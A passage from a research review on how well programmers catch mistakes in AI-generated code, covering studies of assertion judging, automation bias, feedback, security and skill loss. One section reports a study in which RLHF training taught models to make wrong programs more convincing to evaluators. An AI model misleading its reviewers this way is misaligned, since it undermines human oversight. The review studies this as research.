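Braz and colleagues report that the instructions made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Counting both flaws together, reviewers without instructions found 12% of them and the other three groups found 54%, a rate about 4.5 times as high.

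The checklists had no statistically significant additional effect, which is surprising for the tailored one because it nearly gave away the answer. But the groups were small. The tailored checklist's seven-point advantage on MD5 is compatible with anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 28, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Earlier results were mixed. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false positives, and others that found no difference.

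A few sentences of instruction can't have taught anybody cryptography. They must have worked mainly by getting people to use knowledge they already had, which fits the attentional explanation of complacency. The participants' own accounts point the same way. Among those without instructions, the most common reason for missing the logged password was that they had concentrated on something other than security. For MD5 it was lack of knowledge, and this remained the main reason among people who had been looking for security flaws. One reviewer with a checklist had considered the algorithm and judged it a good choice. (People gave these reasons after learning the answer, so they may have misremembered what they were thinking.)

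An earlier experiment by Braz and other colleagues had suggested the same thing. Many developers who missed a common vulnerability found it when they looked again after a warning that it was there. That study had no comparison group, so looking again may have helped even without the warning. The 2022 experiment is stronger because it assigned people to groups at random, although only 165 of the 522 people who opened the study finished it.

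The results are less informative about discrimination. All the reviewers saw the same flawed code, and Braz and colleagues did not report how often people criticised secure code. A hit required identifying the actual flaw, so indiscriminate suspicion wouldn't have been enough. But a reviewer who half noticed the MD5 call may have been readier to mention it after hearing that the researchers cared about security. Some of the gain could therefore come from a lower criterion for reporting flaws, and we can't tell from the study how much.

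### Attention, knowledge and comprehension

Instruction can improve a review in three ways. It can direct reviewers' attention, for example by telling them to "check the boundaries" in the shipping function. It can teach them about faults, such as how programmers confuse `>` with `>=`. It can also build comprehension by having them practice working out what a function does and comparing that with the requirement.

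Telling reviewers what to look for takes little effort, and it was very effective in Braz and colleagues' experiment. It has two likely weaknesses. The effect may fade once nobody repeats the instruction, and reviewers may miss other kinds of fault. For example, a reviewer looking for insecure code could easily miss a wrong shipping charge. None of these experiments measured either problem.

Knowledge of faults should last longer, and many of the reviewers who missed MD5 lacked it. But it helps mainly with faults that have already been catalogued. In theory, comprehension is the most likely to transfer, because it doesn't depend on recognising a familiar pattern. It seems particularly suited to code that does something sensible but not what was required. But it is slow and needs a clear requirement to compare the code with, and the direct evidence that a course can teach it is the weakest.

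Many courses mix all three, which makes their results hard to interpret. Suppose developers who attend a two-day security course then find more security flaws than colleagues who did not attend. The course may have taught them something, or it may only have prompted them to look for security flaws, as a sentence at the top of the review page would have. A fair test would show that sentence to the untrained group.

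## How often programmers miss mistakes in AI output

Most developers who use AI have probably approved incorrect code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 99.1% said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. But measuring what share of mistakes people miss requires an experiment.

### Judging assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, ran such an experiment with 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers. The participants judged assertions that a language model had written. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true and stops the program if it isn't. The ones in this experiment described the result that a function should return. Here are three for the shipping function, where `ret` is the charge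 it returns:

```python
assert ret == (0 if sum(prices) >= 50 else 5)
assert ret == (0 if sum(prices) > 50 else 5)
assert ret in (0, 5)
```

The first line is correct and would have exposed the function's mistake, because the function fails it on an order of exactly 50 euros. The second contains the same mistake, so the function would pass. The third is true of every order but so incomplete that it would catch almost no mistakes. Some researchers hope that developers will one day review a few lines like these instead of the whole program, but this will only work if developers can tell the first line from the second.

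Kaufman and colleagues took 26 short functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Each had one correct and one incorrect assertion, which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. In an online survey, participants reviewed ten examples, half with incorrect assertions. They could assume the function was correct. For each example, they said whether the assertion was correct and how completely it described the function, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

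Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly, so confidence did not help identify which judgments to recheck.

Kaufman and colleagues do not report d′, but their pooled percentages are enough to estimate it. The hit rate is 49.0%, and the false-alarm rate is 100% − 73.9% = 26.1%.

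d′ = z(49.0%) − z(26.1%) = −0.025 + 0.640 = 0.615, or about 0.62

c = −½ [−0.025 − 0.640] = 0.33

A d′ of 0.62 is low. Someone with this sensitivity who saw a correct and an incorrect assertion side by side would pick out the incorrect one about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing. The estimate is rough, partly because pooling people with different thresholds tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for each of them.

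Participants also leaned towards accepting assertions, which is why they accepted 74% of the correct ones but caught only 49% of the wrong ones. With the same d′ and no bias, they would have judged 62% of each kind correctly. A course that only made them more suspicious could therefore raise the share of wrong assertions they caught from 49% to 62%, but they would also reject 38% of the correct ones, up from 26%. Most of the misses would remain, because the main problem is that participants could hardly tell correct assertions from wrong ones.

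The results also vary widely between functions, which the averages don't show. Kaufman and colleagues give separate results for five functions: the three with the largest gap between the two kinds of assertion and the two with the smallest. The last column is again calculated from their percentages using the standard formula.

| What the function does | Wrong assertion rejected | Correct assertion accepted | d′ |
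|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the elements that two lists share | 10% | 92% | 0.14 |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 82% | 18% | 0.02 |
| Checks whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | 18% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Checks whether one of three integers is the sum of the other two | 75% | 82% | 1.61 |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 60% | 61% | 0.54 |

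Each percentage comes from little more than a dozen answers, and choosing the rows with the largest gaps favours extreme results. Still, on the first three functions people barely distinguished correct assertions from incorrect ones. They usually accepted both kinds for the first and third functions, and usually rejected both for the second. So people lean towards acceptance on average across functions, but they can also be too strict.

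Mistakes like the wrong assertion about shared elements are hard to see because, as with the order of exactly 50 euros, the reader has to think of the one kind of input that exposes them. The function should list each shared number once, but the assertion keeps every number in the first list that is also in the second, including repeats. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion passes only if it returns two.

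People took 123 seconds on average to reject a wrong assertion and 97 to accept one. For correct assertions, they took about the same time whichever answer they gave. The Berlin students who caught a false diagnosis also took longer. This doesn't show that more time would have helped those who missed the mistake, since people may slow down to confirm a problem they have already noticed.

Half of the assertions were wrong, a far larger share than developers normally see in code changes. If the low-prevalence effect applies to code, developers would miss more mistakes in ordinary work. But at work they can also run the code, which they can't do in a survey form. Kaufman and colleagues hadn't planned to compare correct with incorrect assertions, but the difference is too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

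### Explanations and how people reason

Kaufman and colleagues had set out to test whether explanations help. Language models usually describe the code they write, and the researchers predicted, before they collected any data, that such a description would improve people's judgments. Participants saw each assertion either with no comment or with one of four kinds:

- an exact comment, which said the same as the assertion
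- an over-specified comment, which added a condition
- an under-specified comment, which left one out
- an incorrect comment, which did both

The comments didn't improve accuracy, even when they were exact. People were right 54.3% of the time with under-specified comments and 62.7% of the time with none. Under-specified comments were significantly worse than exact ones (p = 0.037), although the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. There is stronger evidence that under-specified comments raised confidence, from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with an under-specified one (p = 0.005).

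An accurate comment may not help a reader notice that an assertion is wrong, because it describes the assertion rather than the requirement. The reader still has to compare the assertion with what the function should do. The same problem arises when a coding agent accurately summarises a change based on a misreading of the request.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions with or without comments, then measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled those solutions. Programmers used more of the AI's code when it had comments, regardless of their expertise. This suggests that comments affect how willingly people accept code, but it isn't evidence of over-trust, because adopting a correct solution is sensible.

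To find out how people reached their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud about assertions for the five functions in the table, all with exact comments. The programmers got 39 of 50 right. They often checked each clause of the assertion against the description of the function, which worked well when a whole condition was missing, such as the requirement that all three numbers be integers. They also traced the logic or tried examples.

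People relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases, and they were wrong in 7 of those. They were wrong in 4 of the other 38. The difficulty of the assertions may partly explain this difference, because people fall back on intuition when an assertion is too hard to work through.

The programmers used counterexamples, inputs on which the assertion would fail, in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a mistake and wanted to confirm it. Using counterexamples only to confirm suspicions is a poor way to find silent defects, which raise little suspicion. A course could teach people to look for a counterexample even when they see nothing wrong, as one participant did when he or she tried to break an assertion that seemed right. The think-aloud sessions make teaching this plausible, but they can't show that it would work.

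### Beginners who predict the intended answer

Inexperienced programmers may have too much trouble reading the code to judge it. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 students who had completed one introductory programming course. Each student did five tasks in two steps. They first read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. Then they saw code that the model Code Llama had written and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the code samples were wrong.

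One task was to reverse each word in a list and sort the results. For the words "abc" and "xyz", the correct output is "cba" and "zyx". A faulty version reversed the words a second time at the end, so it returned "abc" and "xyz". Students had to predict this wrong output to get the second step right.

The 32 students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions and 32.5% of the programs. Even students who had understood the description failed on the code 58% of the time. They did much worse on faulty code than on correct code. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, because 29 of the students at least once repeated the answer they had given for the description when the code did something else. The students seemed to be predicting what the code was meant to do, although the researchers had reminded them that it might contain bugs.

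This is suggestive, but the design makes correct code easier, because a student who ignores the code and copies the answers from the first step will score well when the code is right and badly when it is wrong. Students might do this because they trust the model, or because they can't follow the code and the intended answer is the only one they have. The second explanation has good support. Eighteen students reported Python features they didn't know, including `[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Only three said they had gone wrong by assuming the code would work.

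Another limitation is that the test measures how well beginners can trace unfamiliar code, which isn't quite the same as detecting mistakes. Half of the students described cases where they could see that the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return, and ten of them could point to where it departed from the description. They failed the task even though they would have been right to reject the code, so beginners may notice rather more mistakes than the 32.5% suggests.

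### The same code under different labels

Neither experiment can show automation bias in the strict sense. Someone who accepts a wrong assertion may trust the machine too much, or may be no better at judging assertions that a person wrote. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, since everyone who confidently missed a silent defect knew that an agent had written the code. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to show people the same code and change only what they are told about its author, as a few have done.

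In the largest of these experiments, *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a code change and then accept or reject a proposed revision to it. They labelled the revision as the work of either a person or an AI, and gave some participants simple code and others complex code. They expected people under strain to rely more on shortcuts such as the label. Complexity did make people accept more of the incorrect revisions, but the label had no statistically supported effect, either overall or in combination with complexity. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but if trust in AI were the main reason people approve wrong code, a study of this size should have had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

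Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had to find and repair 12 bugs in three Java projects, with 20 minutes per project. GitHub Copilot had written all the faulty code. The 14 participants who knew this fixed 57.7% of the bugs. The other 14 fixed 44.6%, and 11 of them said afterwards that they hadn't realised a model had written the code. The informed group also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the screen.

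The study does not establish that telling people about AI authorship makes them better at detecting bugs. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.042) and comes from two groups of 14. Every piece of generated code contained a bug, so greater suspicion could only help, and the study did not measure false alarms. To succeed, participants had to repair the bug as well as notice it. The informed group used Copilot nearly twice as often, which could have helped with the repairs, although this difference may itself be due to chance. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people review code less carefully when they know a machine wrote it.

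Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they read code. Humans had written all of the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were released, and some faults were added to it. The researchers told participants that their imaginary employer allowed AI-written code as long as it was labelled, then labelled certain passages as AI-written. Each passage was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others.

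People looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex passage of 25 lines. Many said they also reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes jumped just as far between stops, and those jumps get shorter when people read closely. Some of the extra time may have nothing to do with distrust, because the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt as a requirement or as documentation. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults people found, so it isn't clear whether looking longer helped.

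Two experiments with older repair programs, which patch bugs automatically without a language model, had similar results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labelled as machine-made. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Bertram and colleagues in which participants looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a patch was automatic. That might be a bad habit when defects are silent.

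So when only the label changes, people seem to treat AI-written code about the same as other code or a little more warily. The better-supported explanation for their misses is that code, especially complex code, is hard to judge. Outside programming, some evidence suggests that how people treat AI output depends on the task and the person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

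But these experiments may miss the form of automation bias that matters most. They label one piece of code, without the long run of correct advice or the competing tasks that led operators to stop checking. A developer who has accepted good changes from the same agent for three months may behave differently from a participant seeing the label "AI-generated" for the first time. An experiment could test this by having people work with an accurate system for some time before it makes a mistake, as in Berlin, and giving a comparison group the same code from a colleague.

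### An early disagreement about security

The first experiments on whether AI makes people's code less secure are now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. The tasks included encrypting a string, keeping a program out of forbidden folders and adding a row to a database. Thirty-three people could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and 14 could not, but everyone could search the web.

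People with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks, and they were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Together, these findings became a standard argument that AI causes overconfidence.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion. In the study, 58 student programmers implemented a shopping list in C as a linked list, which requires careful memory handling. Those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. The 10% is an upper limit, but later summaries sometimes report it as a measured increase. For instance, *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that the assistant caused "only 10% more security bugs".

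In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), Owura Asare and colleagues had 25 participants solve an easier and a harder problem with and without Copilot. Solutions to the harder problem were more secure with Copilot, but Copilot made no difference to security on the easier one.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Sandoval and colleagues used only C, and Perry and colleagues found mixed effects on their own C task. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing a particular safe practice, such as how to choose a form of encryption, whereas Sandoval and colleagues' shopping-list task mainly tested care with memory. A model that suggests outdated encryption can do harm only in the first kind of task. The assistants also differed. Participants in Perry and colleagues' experiment wrote their own requests and could adjust the model's settings, while Sandoval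 and colleagues used a weaker model with fixed settings.

None of the three experiments measures detection separately. The security of the finished code depends on how many flaws the model suggests, how many of these the person catches and how many they would have made alone. If the model suggests more flaws than a student would make, the results get worse even if the student reviews every suggestion with reasonable care. Perry and colleagues also found that people who gave clearer instructions, or who supplied the function declaration, got more secure code. That improvement comes from the model's output and doesn't require skill at spotting flaws.

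The finding about confidence is closer to evidence of over-trust, since people with the assistant were more confident in their code even though it was less secure. But they too may have lacked the knowledge to judge it, like the reviewers who saw nothing wrong with MD5. All the models in these experiments have also long been superseded. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had already fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%, so the size of any effect in these experiments is weak evidence about current assistants.

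### Wrong programs that become more convincing

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that reviewers can also miss more mistakes after a model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when nothing about the reviewers changes. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, so it also rewards any wrong answers they approve.

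Wen and colleagues asked people to judge answers that a model gave before and after it received such training, with only a few minutes for each answer. The training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at solving the problems. In the set of programming problems, evaluators accepted wrong programs at a rate 18.3 percentage points higher after the training. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote themselves.

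These were small models with a training set-up built for the experiment, so the figure can't be applied to current coding agents. The evaluators had no particular reason to trust one version of the model more than the other, but the second version's mistakes were harder to find. Any measurement of reviewers' skill, such as d′, therefore depends partly on the model whose mistakes they review. People who have learned to find an older model's mistakes may do worse with a newer one without having forgotten anything.

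## Whether experience and feedback improve detection, and whether AI use erodes it

Developers who work with coding agents review code all day, but they rarely find out about the silent defects they approve, so practice alone may not make them better at catching them. In an experiment, researchers can tell developers which defects they missed and measure whether they improve.

### Two rounds of review with feedback in between

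Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants six tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and visibly failed the automatic checks in the third. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had turned out. The second round used different functions with different defects.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The researchers also went through what participants had typed, run and asked the agent, to see how far each review had got:

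| | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

One task shows how these steps differ. The agent had to total each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would probably not have revealed the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero, but would still have had to realise that it should have been zero.

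Nearly everyone did some checking of their own in both rounds, but more people checked something relevant in the second. Of the 20 people who produced revealing evidence in the second round, 19 understood it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first. The other four in the first round were like the Berlin students who opened the right readings without understanding them. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the tasks, the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not.

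This looks like learning and not just suspicion, because participants had to find and repair the actual defect. The defects in the second round were also new, so whatever participants learned seems to have helped with mistakes they had not practised on, at least for the rest of the session.

The improvement doesn't prove that the feedback worked, mainly because every participant got it. By the second round, they had also practised on three tasks, got used to the editor and learned what sort of function to expect. A comparison group that did the same six tasks without seeing any results would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

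The feedback may also have worked as a warning that made participants more suspicious, as practice bursts with feedback did in visual search. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions, said that failing one suggested "there might be a trap in the questions" and led to more thorough checks in the second round. The first row of the table can't rule this out, because more than 90% of participants already did some extra checking in round one, leaving little room for an increase, and the figure doesn't show how much each person checked. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants wrongly changed correct code, so there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′.

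The task order could also have helped. Each participant saw the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds, so someone who learned that their second solution was wrong might have looked harder at the second task of the next round. Nothing suggests that anyone noticed the pattern, but a future experiment could easily avoid it.

Finally, some of the silent defects were much harder to find than others:

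| What the function does | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merges overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Lists who attended each class | Leaves people out of their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Reports each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest one | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Orders a waiting list | Keeps a person's first-listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
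| Merges duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Totals each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The hardest was a boundary mistake like the one in the shipping function, with `<=` where the code needed `<`. When tasks differ this much, who gets which task in which round could affect the measured improvement. The researchers varied which set of three tasks came first, and the two sets were about equally hard (participants fixed 14 of 36 silent defects in one and 14 of 35 in the other). Unequal difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But only about six people attempted each silent defect in each round, so any adjustment for difficulty is rough. Even if we ignore that problem, the data are compatible with a true improvement of about 2 to 46 percentage points.

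### Confidence stayed high

Participants were highly confident in 79% of their misses across the two rounds, and the feedback did not measurably change their calibration. Their average confidence on tasks with a silent defect was 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second, even though they had just learned that some of their confident verdicts were wrong.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the silent defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were not much use for comparing people, since those who generally rated themselves highly did not spend longer or run more tests than others. But a developer might still learn more from asking "Did I check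 this as carefully as I usually do?" than "Am I sure?"

Successful reviews also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect. Participants who fixed the defect spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither heart rate nor eye movements reliably distinguished successful reviews from unsuccessful ones, so a tool would have little basis for using these signals to detect inattentive reviewers.

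### After a visible failure

Several participants said that an obvious failure had made them more careful. When the silent defect came in the task right after an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an obvious failure prompts closer scrutiny, which fades after one success.

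This is plausible, but the evidence is very thin. The 11 cases come from six people, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.046). The drop is also oddly large. Participants fixed about two in five silent defects overall, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. If extra vigilance had worn off, the success rate should have fallen back to around 40%, but it fell to 9%. One success in 11 is just about compatible with a true rate of 40%, so much of the contrast could be luck. Alternatively, a correct result may have reassured people so much that they checked less than they would have at the start.

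In Berlin, the extra checking after a failure lasted much longer. But it may be easier to keep opening a fixed list of readings than to keep thinking of new ways code could be wrong.

### Programming skill and experience with AI

Programming skill seems to help more than familiarity with AI. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and people who often handed multi-step tasks to an agent did no better than people who rarely did.

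There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages amount to about two of 12 defects for beginners and eight of 14 for advanced programmers. Participants also rated their own skill. The trend was still statistically significant (p = 0.041), and differences in the ability to repair code don't seem to be the main explanation, because participants fixed all but four of the 30 defects they recognised from their own checks. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

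*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found something similar with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with the help of a language model. For a third method, they only read a description. The researchers then put mistakes into the two finished methods and a ready-made version of the third, such as a plus changed to a minus or a number off by one. Participants had to find the mistakes by reading the code, without running it.

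People who rated their programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale took about 37% less time per mistake found. Skill at using language models for coding had no significant effect. Each additional year of professional experience, however, was associated with about 5% more time. The analysis compares people with the same self-rated skill, so this doesn't mean that experience makes people worse at finding mistakes. Someone who needed ten years to reach a given level may well be slower than someone who got there in three. The result suggests that years of work are a poor measure of skill, as they were in Basili and Selby's experiment.

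Using AI a lot plausibly does not improve detection by itself, since it teaches people how to phrase requests but seldom shows them which changes contained a silent defect. But neither experiment was designed to test this, both relied on self-reported AI use, and the samples were so small that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

The link with programming skill is a correlation too, so it doesn't show that a programming course would improve review. People who are good at programming may also be more careful, or may enjoy looking for mistakes. The link does give some hope for training, since people can learn to program, but most take years to become advanced programmers, and the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment still missed six of 14 silent defects.

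An employer may also find it hard to tell who has the necessary skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Chatbot users who had scored higher on a web programming quiz built more accurate games, while agent users built accurate games whatever their quiz scores. In both groups, students with higher scores understood their finished code better. An employer who saw only the agent users' games could therefore not have identified the students most able to explain or check them.

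### Whether people learn less when AI writes the code

If code review depends on programming skill, AI could weaken review by doing the work through which people used to learn that skill. Some developers say their own skills are already fading. Developers who have forgotten a skill may review as badly as those who never learned it, but most experiments so far test only whether people learn less while using AI.

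The best known of these studies, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. None had used it before, and they had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and half could also use a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

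The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a fairly large difference (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, whose summary of the experiment gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is only about 15. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

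The quiz covered concepts, code reading and debugging, with debugging tested by asking people to find and explain errors in short pieces of code. The gap between the groups was largest in debugging and smallest in code reading. Debugging is the part of the quiz closest to code review, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance. They think people without AI did better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to sort them out. The typical programmer without AI met three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and the errors met by those without AI more often involved ideas that the quiz tested. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants likewise thought that the mistakes they had made while programming showed them where to look for the inserted ones.

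Not everyone who used AI did badly. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
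| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the result | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. This is weak evidence that developers can keep learning if they ask the right questions, because the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared, and those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling already. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people a way to use the assistant.

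### What students remember of code they submitted

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with computer science students at the University of New South Wales. Fifty-five students had 30 minutes to write three short functions in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with all AI features removed. They then answered ten questions about the tasks without access to their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

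| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the three tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The ChatGPT group learned less to begin with, possibly just because its members spent almost eight minutes less on the tasks, but they didn't forget significantly faster. Bergh and colleagues note that their experiment can't separate the effects of time and mental effort. The distinction matters for a course on code review, because too little time would call for spending longer on the code, while too little effort would call for engaging with it differently. It may not matter much to a teacher, since students who can finish sooner usually will.

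The ChatGPT users also varied in how much they left to the model. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution they got back. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The averages combine both groups, so they may understate what happened to those who handed over the whole task.

Recall is a rather indirect measure of review skill, because a reviewer has the code on the screen and doesn't need to remember it. One question asked students to reproduce a line of code they had submitted. Immediately after the session, 85% of those without AI did so accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. Questions on general programming concepts and unusual inputs are more relevant to review, but Bergh and colleagues tested for differences only in the total score.

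### Finding mistakes in code written with AI

In a study by Oertel and colleagues, participants found 88.5% of the mistakes in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They rarely marked correct code as wrong in code they had written alone (3 of 127 marks) or with AI (4 of 116), but did so more often in the unfamiliar code (17 of 134).

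Participants may have done slightly worse at reviewing code they had written with AI because they remembered less of it. The researchers inserted the mistakes after each participant's solution had passed a set of tests, so participants could find a mistake by remembering what the line used to say. They reported doing so for 59% of the mistakes they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the code written with AI. Memory doesn't help with a silent defect that was there from the start, because the reviewer has never seen a correct version. The results for unfamiliar code are therefore a better guide to how well developers review an agent's changes. Participants missed a third of the mistakes in that code, even though the methods were short and they knew that there were mistakes to find.

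Balepur and colleagues' students also understood their code much less well when an agent had written it. The seven who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on questions about the finished code, while the six who accepted changes automatically by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. Both groups were small, and the file-by-file group had also done better on the quiz beforehand. Even that group scored below the average of the students who had written or adapted the code themselves. Reading an agent's changes may therefore not replace writing code as a way to understand it, which matters for developers who expect to stay in practice by reviewing.

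### Evidence from outside programming

Other experiments suggest that AI does not always get in the way of learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI during a study session did better on a test afterward than students who could not, and they kept a smaller advantage a week later. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. Some of the advantage may have come from cheating, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but an advantage remained when the researchers excluded the students who broke them.

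*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such research, also cites trials with a total of 1,222 participants in which AI help improved performance at the time but harmed it afterwards, when people had to work alone. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. This fits Shen and Tamkin's six patterns, but again the participants chose what to ask for. Participants also chose whether to ask for AI help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but some may have asked because they were slower to begin with.

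So AI can probably help or hinder learning, depending on whether people use it to understand the material or to avoid having to. The programming experiments are less encouraging, perhaps because their participants, like most developers at work, had a task to finish and an assistant that could finish it for them.

This evidence doesn't show that AI use erodes a skill people already have. Shen and Tamkin tested programmers on a library that was new to them, about an hour after they started, and Bergh and colleagues followed beginners for two days. Neither experiment had anyone review AI-written code. Experienced developers who stop writing code might slowly lose the ability to spot mistakes in it, or they might keep it through regular review. To find out, researchers would have to test the same developers on new sets of correct and faulty code before and after a year or two of heavy AI use,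 and compare them with colleagues who kept writing most of their own code.

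## Training studies with professional developers

Few studies have trained professional developers to work with AI-written code and measured the effect. The most informative is *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (2026), in which Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues compared the security of programs that twelve developers built before and after a course. They measured the finished code, so a developer could do well without getting better at finding mistakes.

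### A security course for developers who build with AI

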